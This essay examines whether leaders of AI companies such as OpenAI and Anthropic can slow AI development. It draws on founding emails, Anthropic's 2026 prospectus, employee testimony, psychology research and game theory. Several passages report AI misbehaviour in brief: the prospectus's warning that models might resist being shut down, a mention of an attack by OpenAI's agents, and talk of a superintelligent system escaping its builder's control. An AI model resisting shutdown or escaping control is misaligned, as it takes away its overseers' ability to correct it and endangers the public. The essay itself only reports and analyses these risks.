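In an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, might begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get start-up-style pay. Musk replied that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

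Altman held both the inevitability claim and the replaceability argument in private before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent them later to excuse a business he was already running. But he was also asking Elon Musk for help, and Musk was rich and already feared Google, so the argument was likely to appeal to him. Altman gave no reasons for thinking that nobody could stop AI, and went straight from that claim to who should build it first.

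His public statements that year differed from the email more in emphasis than in substance. He favoured regulation in both the email and his essay on superhuman machine intelligence, but the rivalry with Google was much plainer in private. When OpenAI launched that December, its founders spoke of working for humanity rather than beating Google.

In a later email, Altman wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual ...". The technology was to belong to everyone. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reports that he proposed a leadership group of five, including himself and Musk, to govern it, and that he wanted to separate the researchers' pay from what they built to avoid conflicts of interest. Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

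Musk mainly feared DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In a 2016 email he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*). Under oath in 2026, he said that Google's co-founder Larry Page had dismissed his worries about AI in 2015 and called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the court, according to Fortune (2026).

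The emails show that Musk feared Google, but the story about Page depends on Musk's memory. He also had a reason to tell it, because he wanted jurors to believe that he had funded OpenAI out of concern for humanity. If the story is true, a quarrel between two men helped to create the company that later released ChatGPT. Individuals would then have had a great deal of influence over how the industry started, whatever influence they had later.

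### Control and money

OpenAI cost more to run than its founders had expected. Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an exhibit listed in The Tech Emails Files. In another exchange with Altman, Musk wrote that he did not want to fund something that went in "what turns out to be the wrong direction".

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company, and on 15 September 2017 Musk registered Open Artificial Technologies as the proposed company. OpenAI says that he wanted majority equity and full control, and left when he did not get them. It published this account during Musk's lawsuit to show that he had once sought the kind of company he was now attacking. The registration is evidence that he sought a for-profit company, but it does not show how much control he demanded.

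A letter from the same month supports more of OpenAI's version. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They then argued against setting up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same letter, reproduced in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, they also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

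Brockman and Sutskever were also negotiating and had their own positions to protect. But they worked with Altman and could not tell what drove him, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from his essays.

The court record also includes extracts from Brockman's private journal. In one entry from 2017, he asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. In another, he wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context. Brockman was writing for himself and had nobody to impress, so the entries are good evidence that he thought about money and also had scruples, but they cannot show which of the two determined what he did.

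Also in 2017, Altman said publicly that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. That year, he and his co-founders were bargaining over who would hold the shares. He may still have meant what he said, since the talks with Musk failed and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being.

### Why Anthropic's founders left

In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, Anthropic's founders said they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first from the start. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, they also said they wanted a different approach to developing safer AI.

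In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Dario Amodei and his colleagues took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation far more seriously than Altman did. They also distrusted Altman, because they thought he had not been open about OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and that he told people what they wanted to hear, so that they discovered too late that he had misled them. Amodei thought that the fate of humanity might depend on OpenAI's leaders, so he saw this behaviour as a danger to everyone rather than as ordinary corporate manoeuvring.

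The two versions are compatible, because a person who cares about safety will worry about whether he can trust his boss. But the founders' public version leaves out Altman. Hao's account of his conduct comes from the people who broke with him, so it is better evidence of what the founders believed about him than of what he did.

She also describes how work that began as safety research helped make OpenAI a commercial success. Her examples include scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The company decided how to use the results of research that safety-minded researchers had chosen to do, and many of them came to feel that Altman had turned their work against its purpose.

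Hao thinks the cautious and the enthusiastic camps had more in common than they admitted. Both spoke of AGI as "an increasingly foregone conclusion", and both claimed the moral authority to control its development themselves. The way the companies were founded fits her description. Musk and Altman distrusted Google and started OpenAI. Amodei distrusted Altman and started Anthropic. Musk started xAI after losing the struggle over OpenAI. Each of these men could have opposed a company he feared without building another, but each chose to add a competitor to a race he considered dangerous.

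### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the prospectus for its sale of shares. The company wrote it to attract investors, but the legal risk of a false statement makes it more reliable than an essay in some places and less revealing in others. Lawyers list nearly every risk, because investors can sue over a hidden risk that later comes true but have little to sue over when a listed one never does.

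The length of the warnings therefore proves less than the headlines implied. Anthropic gave 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, while SpaceX used 38 pages. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. Few of these companies mention human extinction, but Anthropic's executives had talked about it for years, so leaving it out would have been hard to defend.

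Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says the company's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and made Anthropic sound as much as possible like a normal company. Critics such as the AI Now Institute argue that warnings of extinction attract investors. If Anthropic's executives and bankers believed that, they had good reason to emphasize the risk in the prospectus, but on thezvi's reading they played it down. Lawyers' caution may explain part of the difference between the prospectus and Amodei's statement.

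The passages about the business are stronger evidence, because they describe how Anthropic earns its money. The company told investors that its success depends in large part on continuing to build the most capable models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes an earlier draft in which Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (Yeni Şafak) reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing models, it would start to lose sales within months.

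Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, Financial Express reported from the amended prospectus. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's leaders must now keep sales growing fast to pay for these commitments, which makes any long slowdown expensive. But they signed the contracts themselves, most of them after years of warning about a race, so they are partly responsible if competition now drives the company's decisions.

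The law does not oblige Anthropic's executives to put profit first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, according to its prospectus, must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's use of computing power is another measure of its priorities. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety work. This figure understates the effort because some safety research needs little computing, but it is still low for a company whose chief executive argues for pacing AI development.

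### What Anthropic asked for in Washington

Lobbying papers offer a similar comparison, because companies write them for legislators and their staff. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on incident reporting and outside evaluation, including, critics said, parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the first press report, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the wording on state law.

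Six weeks later Amodei publicly asked for much more, including a government power to block models and freedom for the states to go further than federal law. Tech Trenches treats the draft as what Anthropic really wanted. The draft may instead have been what Anthropic thought Congress might pass, or the criticism may have changed the company's mind. A second draft bill, written after the essay, would help show which explanation is right.

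Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has made a similar charge against OpenAI. He said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

### What employees say

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts viewed more than 170 million times, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that their executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

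If he is right, executives understate their fear in public, rather than exaggerating it as is usually suspected. His explanation of why they carry on anyway matches what Amodei says openly. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He told WIRED that colleagues spoke of "crunch time" for humanity, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

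Coxon is a useful witness partly because he left Anthropic before completing the six months required to receive any of his shares. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also weakened his own case by saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he worried that growing pressure would lead it to cut corners. But he had worked there for only four months, and he named none of the executives he had heard speaking privately.

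People who resign in protest are likely to be more alarmed than those who stay, but Evan Hubinger, who stayed, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), and he put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His statement went against his employer's interests about seven weeks before it published its prospectus, so strategy is an unlikely motive.

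There is more reason to believe that Hubinger is sincere than that his estimate is right. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Hubinger stated no such condition, so the two estimates do not measure quite the same thing. Neither man can check his estimate against past cases, because there are none.

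In November 2026 a broader but anonymous group spoke to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. It reported that many employees thought the strongest internal models were unsafe to release. Some wanted to stop training, while others thought the problem could be fixed. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety, or thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

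Amodei's essay the following week supported part of the report. According to VandeHei and Allen, it confirmed that Anthropic had delayed both its releases and its next training run. The number of employees who share these fears is still unknown. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff in September, so two dozen people, some of them outside the companies, cannot establish what "many" employees think. Contented employees also have less reason to call a journalist.

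One option discussed was to keep the strongest models inside the companies, which would protect the public from misuse of a released model. But as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Only the employees who want to stop training are asking for a change that would slow development itself.

A survey can reach people who would not resign in protest or talk to a reporter. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. It asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

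AI researchers as a whole were much less worried about speed in 2023 than the insiders who spoke out in 2026. Events in those three years may have changed people's minds, and the 85% who did not answer the survey may have held different views. Most of the researchers also worked outside the frontier companies and had never seen an unreleased model. The survey question was what pace would be best, so the answers do not show whether researchers who wanted slower progress thought anyone could bring it about.

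## What psychology has found about power, commitment and rationalisation

AI executives are the main source of evidence on how much they control, and their jobs may affect their judgment. Psychologists have studied how power, past choices and expectations change what people believe, mostly in experiments on students. Economists and management scholars have studied chief executives by examining their share options and their companies' annual reports. None of this research was on the head of a frontier AI company, so it can suggest which errors to look for but not show that any particular person makes them.

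### Power and the feeling of control

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer defined the illusion as expecting a chance of success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that people would have this illusion in situations of pure chance that had some feature of a game of skill, such as a choice or a competitor. In one of her studies, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, and a researcher later offered to buy them back. Those who had picked their own ticket asked for $8.67 on average, while those whose ticket was picked for them asked for $1.96.

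Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of Langer's studies, in which some people learned their three lottery numbers over successive days and others learned all three at once. She then let them swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among those who had learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

Someone may keep a lottery ticket for fear of regret without believing it is more likely to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments on the belief itself, with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. A blog post, *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), had already questioned how robust Langer's results were, citing four replication experiments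 from 1995.

A related finding has held up better. Langer and Jane Roth had people predict coin tosses and rigged the feedback. Those who "won" early rated their ability higher than those whose wins came later. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replication attempts, lists an online replication that found the same effect, but smaller than expected. Most founders of leading AI companies had a run of early successes, and it is hard for anyone, including them, to say how much of it was luck.

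*Illusory Control* (Fast, Gruenfeld, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that feeling powerful led people to overestimate their control over events. In one experiment, people wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. They could then win a cash prize by predicting the roll of a die, and chose whether to roll it themselves or let someone else do it. Everyone who had written about having power chose to roll, compared with 58% of those who had written about lacking it and just under 70% of a neutral group. In further experiments, people who felt powerful also thought they could influence matters far beyond their reach, such as the national economy.

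Power may also make risks seem smaller. Anderson and Galinsky (2006), in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking*, reported five studies in which people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them.

Some related results have failed to replicate. In 2010, Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported, from a test of 42 people, that those who held an expansive pose for two minutes became more willing to gamble than those who held a cramped one. When Ranehill and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 200 people, the expansive posers said they felt more powerful but took no more risks. Writing about power is a different method from posing, so this failure doesn't refute the other findings, but it shows that a passing feeling of power need not change what people do. Years of real authority might change people more, or might teach them the limits of their authority.

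Chief executives have real power, which makes an illusion of control hard to identify in them. Zuckerberg claims that any laboratory can slow down alone, and he could slow Meta tomorrow because he holds a majority of the votes. If his claim reflects an illusion of control, the illusion must concern something outside his authority, such as how his rivals would respond.

### Staying with a failing choice

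Escalation of commitment means putting more into a chosen course after bad results because one is responsible for choosing it. In the classic demonstration, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students each played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Some students studied the figures and gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. They then learned that, five years later, the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion. The other students made only this last decision, after learning that a predecessor had made the first one.

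Students gave a division the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had then done badly. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave the same task to o4-mini, an OpenAI language model, 2,000 times. The model favoured whichever division was doing well, as one would expect of someone who cared only about future earnings.

| The first $10 million | Average share of the $20 million that Staw's students gave the same division | Average share that the model gave it in Barkett and colleagues |
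|---|---|---|
| Own choice, did badly | about $13 million | $4.65 million |
| Own choice, did well | about $9 million | $14.41 million |
| Predecessor's choice, did badly | about $9 million | $5.18 million |
| Predecessor's choice, did well | about $8 million | $14.19 million |

The model behaved differently when Barkett and colleagues cast it as a vice-president who had championed a failing division for two decades and had stock options and a reputation tied to it. In that role, it gave the division 69% of the money on average. The model may simply have been playing the character in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about people.

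Staw's experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to being unable to get off the tiger, because it isolates one reason for staying on, the need to justify an earlier choice. A rider stays on because getting off is dangerous. Staw's students could abandon the failing division without losing anything, yet those who had chosen it gave it about $4 million more than those who had inherited it. Both groups saw the same poor results, so the difference came from having made the choice. An AI founder may have both reasons to stay. Anthropic's spending commitments would make a slowdown expensive for anyone who ran the company, but the need to justify past decisions mainly affects the people who made them.

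The parallel is incomplete, because Staw's students heard that their division was losing money, whereas revenue at the leading AI companies has grown fast. The bad news for AI executives is mostly about safety, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. So the executives can carry on because business is good, without needing to justify their past decisions.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation, as participants put more money into the more promising division. The study left out a step in which Staw asked the responsible students to justify their first decision, and writing a justification may strengthen a commitment.

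*Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) found no escalation either, even though it used the condition in which the students in Staw's study had escalated most. People who believed that outside forces controlled their lives moved money away from the failing division, while those who believed that they controlled their own lives ignored the bad news and split the money about evenly.

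The rest of the record is mixed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists the Polish failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. A 2012 review of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that people persist more after spending more money or time, but published studies tend to favour positive results, so a review of them can overstate an effect. Białek and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the same people persisted more after past spending in a hypothetical story but did the reverse in a task that measured their behaviour. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but making the first choice isn't always enough to produce it.

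Studies of bankers are a better guide to executives than studies of students. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. This fits escalation of commitment, since the managers who approved a loan would be slow to admit that it had failed. But new managers also have a reason to write off bad loans while they can still blame their predecessors.

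If responsibility for the first decision is the problem, a company could give the second decision to someone else. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this remedy in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. It may fail when the two people are close, because *Vicarious entrapment* reports that people who feel psychologically connected to an earlier decision-maker tend to keep funding that person's failing project. One of the paper's opening examples is a nuclear power plant on Long Island whose cost rose from an estimated $70 million to more than $6 billion, though it never operated commercially. A successor promoted from inside an AI company, such as Koray Kavukcuoglu at Google DeepMind, might also feel bound by choices he did not make.

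Another common proposal is to hold people accountable for how they reach decisions, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt to replicate the benefits. Observers may also reward persistence. In recent experiments, they entrusted 29% more money to people who had stuck with a failing course than to people who had abandoned one. A founder who refuses to change direction may be protecting investors' trust as well as their own pride.

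### Liking what seems bound to happen

People also come to terms with outcomes they did not choose. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) tested whether people like an outcome more when it starts to seem more likely. Surveys had long shown that people tend to expect the outcomes they favour. In the 1980 American election, the correlation between expecting a candidate to win and favouring him averaged 0.51, where 1 would be a perfect match. But voters' preferences might have shaped their expectations, or the reverse.

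To separate the two explanations, Kay and colleagues varied how likely people thought an outcome was. Just before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different information about how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win, and asked how desirable each result would be. Partisans rated a candidate's victory as more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed him. In a second study, 203 undergraduates rated a large or small rise or cut in tuition fees after being told how likely it was. In both studies, the effect appeared only when people had a strong stake in the outcome.

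The researchers divide this effect into "sweet lemons", when people warm to an unwelcome outcome as it becomes more likely, and "sour grapes", when they cool towards an attractive outcome as it becomes less likely. Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports related behaviour outside the laboratory. In its three field studies, one of them on a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, people justified a change more once it had taken effect.

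This could lead people who believe superintelligence is inevitable to approve of it. Suppose an engineer decides that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does. If the effect carries over to AI, she will begin to see more good in it and less harm, though she has learned nothing new about either. She may then say that nobody can stop it and that nobody should, and treat these as independent reasons for carrying on, even though believing the first led her to believe the second. A pause would also look less attractive to her because it seemed impossible to achieve.

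Amodei's description of a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" is consistent with rationalisation, but he could have reached the same view by weighing each question separately. Surveys of AI staff could help distinguish these explanations. If staff are rationalising, their support for a slowdown should rise when it starts to look achievable, even if their estimate of the danger stays the same.

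Experiments on new rules suggest that people justify a restriction that is definitely coming and resist one that they might still avoid. So calling an outcome "inevitable" may discourage opposition more than calling it "likely". But the students and voters in Kay and colleagues' studies could do little about a fee rise or an election. AI executives help to bring about the future they predict and profit from it, so they have reasons to like it that those participants lacked.

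### Passing responsibility on

Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement describes eight ways people avoid guilt when they do things they would normally condemn. They may justify an act by a higher purpose, give it a milder name or compare it with something worse. They may play down its consequences, or dehumanise or blame its victims. They may also displace responsibility by treating an authority or outside pressure as the real cause of what they do, or diffuse it by pointing to how many others took part.

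Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) tested diffusion of responsibility by asking college students to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were fake. Students chose stronger shocks when they believed the machine would deliver the average of three people's settings. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) later surveyed 246 staff at prisons in three southern American states. Members of the execution teams used all the mechanisms most, including denial of personal responsibility, while staff who comforted the families rejected these mechanisms. The survey shows that people involved in real executions think this way, but it cannot establish whether the work taught them to or whether people who already thought this way were more likely to take it on.

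The replaceability argument can displace responsibility, because it presents a rival as the real cause of whatever happens. Saying that the whole industry is racing can diffuse responsibility. Either claim may be true and still serve as an excuse. But someone who would slow down if competitors did too has a strong reason to seek an agreement with them, while someone who only wants an excuse does not.

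Feeling powerful leads people to overrate their influence, and fear of blame gives them a reason to underrate it, so power and responsibility should distort executives' accounts in opposite directions. Which effect is stronger may depend on the question. Executives have a motive to claim control when asked whether their company can build superintelligence safely, and a motive to deny it when asked who started the race. These answers need not contradict each other, because the first concerns control over a finished system and the second concerns control over development. But executives' estimates of their own power are poor evidence of how much they have, and correcting for the error requires knowing its direction.

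### Chief executives in the field

Researchers can seldom study chief executives in a laboratory, so they look for signs of character in company records. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2008) used share options, which let an executive buy the company's stock at a fixed price. Chief executives already depend on their company for their salary and reputation, so a prudent one cashes in some options once the share price is well above that fixed price. Malmendier and Tate counted chief executives as overconfident if they held valuable options until the last year before expiry.

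Among 394 large American companies, the odds of buying another company were 65% higher under a chief executive whom this measure classed as overconfident. Investors reacted worse to these purchases, and the buyer's shares fell by 0.9% around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other buyers. The measure would work badly for the founders of AI companies, who may keep their shares to keep their votes.

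Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, studied narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Few executives would sit a personality test, so the researchers combined four indirect indicators: how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how prominently press releases featured the chief executive, how often he or she said "I" in interviews, and how his or her pay compared with that of the second-best-paid executive. Companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, though on average they did no better or worse than others.

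One of these indicators, saying "I", has since lost support. Carey and colleagues (2015) compared personality scores with speech and writing from 4,811 people and found almost no relation between narcissism and use of the word. Pay and photographs are also ambiguous, because a board may pay a founder well, and a publicity department may feature the founder's photograph, for reasons unrelated to narcissism.

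Even so, both studies are evidence against the idea that competition alone decides what companies do. The executives Chatterjee and Hambrick studied worked in one sector over the same years, and their companies still behaved differently depending on who led them. But a chief executive can largely decide, with the board's approval, whether to buy another company. Neither study shows that one leader can change the pace of a whole industry.

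### Who rises, and what the office does

Power may make people overconfident, or overconfident people may be better at winning power. Experiments such as the one with the die assign the feeling of power at random, so they isolate its effect. Studies of serving chief executives cannot separate the two explanations, because everyone in them already has power.

Goel and Thakor (2008) used a mathematical model to show how promotion alone could fill the top jobs with overconfident people, even if the job itself changed no one. In the model, many managers compete for promotion and the board picks the one with the best results. Managers who underestimate risk take bigger risks. Many of them do badly, but the best result is likely to come from one of them, so the board tends to promote someone who underestimates risk even though it was selecting only for success.

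Beliefs about AI may similarly filter who works at AI companies. Someone who thinks no company can build superintelligence safely is unlikely to found an AI company and may resign from one, as Jacob Coxon did. Those who remain will mostly think their participation helps. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even if they are all honest and unbiased, because people who disagreed were less likely to join or stay.

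If promotion and self-selection explain how AI leaders think, replacing one of them with another candidate from the same pool will change little, but a board that searched more widely could find someone who thinks differently. If the office changes people, even an outsider may come to think like the predecessor. None of these field studies measured the same people before and after they took the job, which could help distinguish the two explanations.

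Nobody can diagnose a particular executive from these findings. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was psychologically fit for office, and 1,189 said he was not. Goldwater sued the magazine and won. The American Psychiatric Association later ruled that its members should not offer a professional opinion on public figures they have not examined.

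We can infer little about one case from an average, even a sound one. Overconfident chief executives bought other companies more often, but many acquisitions have nothing to do with overconfidence. Musk founded xAI after losing the struggle over OpenAI. He may have been overconfident or may have assessed his rivals fairly, and his public record is compatible with both.

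## What theory says: momentum, competition and the logic of a race

A founder can judge the risks of AI soundly and still have little effect on what gets built, if someone else would have built it anyway. Whether someone would depends on how technologies develop and how rivals respond to each other. Historians, political scientists and economists have general theories about both. These theories show what would have to be true to conclude that "no one can stop this", but they cannot measure how much control AI executives have.

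### Whether technology runs by itself

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. It is most often associated with the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner. In a book published in English in 1964, Ellul argued that modern societies look for the most efficient method in every field, and that once everyone accepts efficiency as the test, little is left to choose. Winner, writing in 1977, described how people adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have. For example, a company that has ordered years of data-centre capacity has a reason to find uses for it, whatever its original plans were.

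Dotson (2015) argues in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities* that both men thought technology escapes control because societies neglect to examine it, not because it obeys laws of its own. Efficiency and profit crowd out other values, and governments leave companies and markets to sort good technologies from bad ones. Dotson quotes the historian Rosalind Williams, who saw "market determinism reified in a technological product" more than technological determinism.

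This version of the theory leaves room for responsibility, which a theory that AI follows laws of its own would not. If AI is out of control because legislatures have not tried to control it, they could start. Dotson also thinks, as O'Sullivan does, that believing a technology is inevitable helps to make it so. People who believe this see government's job as helping citizens adapt, so nobody steers the technology and it arrives as predicted. He cites American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when talk of "agribusiness" made large industrial farms seem like the next stage of history and made government support for them look like common sense, though that support was a political choice.

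Dotson's example shows that such talk can accompany a policy and help justify it. It is weaker evidence that the talk caused the policy, because companies that stood to gain from industrial farming would have lobbied for it however it was described.

The usual objection to determinism comes from social constructivists, who study how people choose among competing designs. Their best-known case is the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s, young men enjoyed the speed and danger of the high-wheeled bicycle, while many other riders wanted one they could mount without fear of falling. The low "safety" bicycle won, but it seems the obvious design only in hindsight. AI developers have had comparable choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights and whether to found a nonprofit or a company.

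Constructivists have shown many times that the bicycle could have been designed differently, but it is harder to show that it might never have been built at all. Most AI executives who call AI inevitable mean that some form of it will arrive, so evidence that people can choose among designs does not refute them.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power networks, took a middle position that he called technological momentum. People can choose the direction of a young system. As it grows, it gathers money, equipment, trained people and institutions that want it to continue, and it becomes more expensive to redirect. Hughes thought people could still change the course of a mature system, but that doing so took much more force. On this account, constructivists are mostly right about a technology's early years, and determinists are closer to the truth later.

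Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. In 2015 a few people exchanging emails could decide what kind of organisation OpenAI would be. By late 2026 Anthropic had committed to so much spending that changing course would mean dealing with suppliers, shareholders and customers who were relying on those commitments. But AI's momentum needs constant renewal, because AI companies replace their chips every few years, whereas a power station runs for decades. They must keep raising money to do this, so investors could slow the industry by declining to fund the next round.

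### How competition selects

Momentum explains why a large system is hard to redirect, but not why so many different societies build the same systems. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, proposed an explanation in 2015. He began by arguing that constructivist and determinist claims can both be true, because they often apply at different scales. Someone who studies one laboratory for five years will see people arguing and choosing, while a comparison of whole countries over two centuries will show nearly all of them acquiring railways, electricity and modern armies, whatever their leaders preferred.

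Dafoe then proposed that military and economic competition could produce the large-scale pattern, while accepting that people make choices at the small scale. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves to use them. Some of these combinations make a society richer or stronger in war than its neighbours. Neighbours without them may lose wars or markets, or copy them to avoid losing. Over time, the powerful combinations spread everywhere, even if nobody planned it and many people disliked it. He called this theory military–economic adaptationism, and treated it as a special case of a broader idea in which many kinds of pressure, including people's tastes and values, select among technologies.

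The theory predicts that rivals under strong pressure will come to resemble one another in whatever makes them powerful, but may still differ in everything else. Applied to AI, it implies that the United States and China will both end up with very capable systems. It makes no clear prediction about much of what people want to steer, such as who will own the systems, whether anyone will be able to download them, and how long developers will test them first.

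The mechanism depends on several conditions. Rivals must be close enough to threaten each other, because a country or company with a long lead can show restraint without falling behind. The technology must also make its adopters stronger. If a superintelligent system escaped its builder's control, the builder would gain no advantage, so competition would not favour those who built such systems (though they might find this out too late). Competitors can also remove the pressure themselves if they can bind one another by treaty and check that everyone complies.

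Competition can also act too slowly to constrain decisions about AI. Between states, it can take generations to eliminate the weak, whereas AI companies make their decisions in months. An executive could easily set the direction for ten years before competition corrected him. But executives act on their forecasts of what rivals will do instead of waiting to be overtaken, so a mistaken forecast can push them as hard as real competition would.

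The argument can also become circular. If the spread of a technology is taken as proof that it gave an advantage, the theory can't be proved wrong. A fair test needs a separate measure of the advantage, taken before the outcome is known. It also needs cases in which a society gave up a useful weapon or never built it, and a few such cases exist.

### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the role of forecasts precisely. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pace or race. The tables below list company A's payoff before company B's, and a higher number is better for that company.

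**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Assurance game**

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, company A does better by racing whatever company B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B paces, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both paced. A promise to pace doesn't change this unless someone can enforce it, because each company gains by breaking its promise while the other keeps it.

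The assurance game differs only when B paces. A then gets 4 by pacing too and 3 by racing ahead, perhaps because racing ahead endangers A as well. If B races, A is still better off racing. So the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies pace and one in which both race. These are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its own choice alone.

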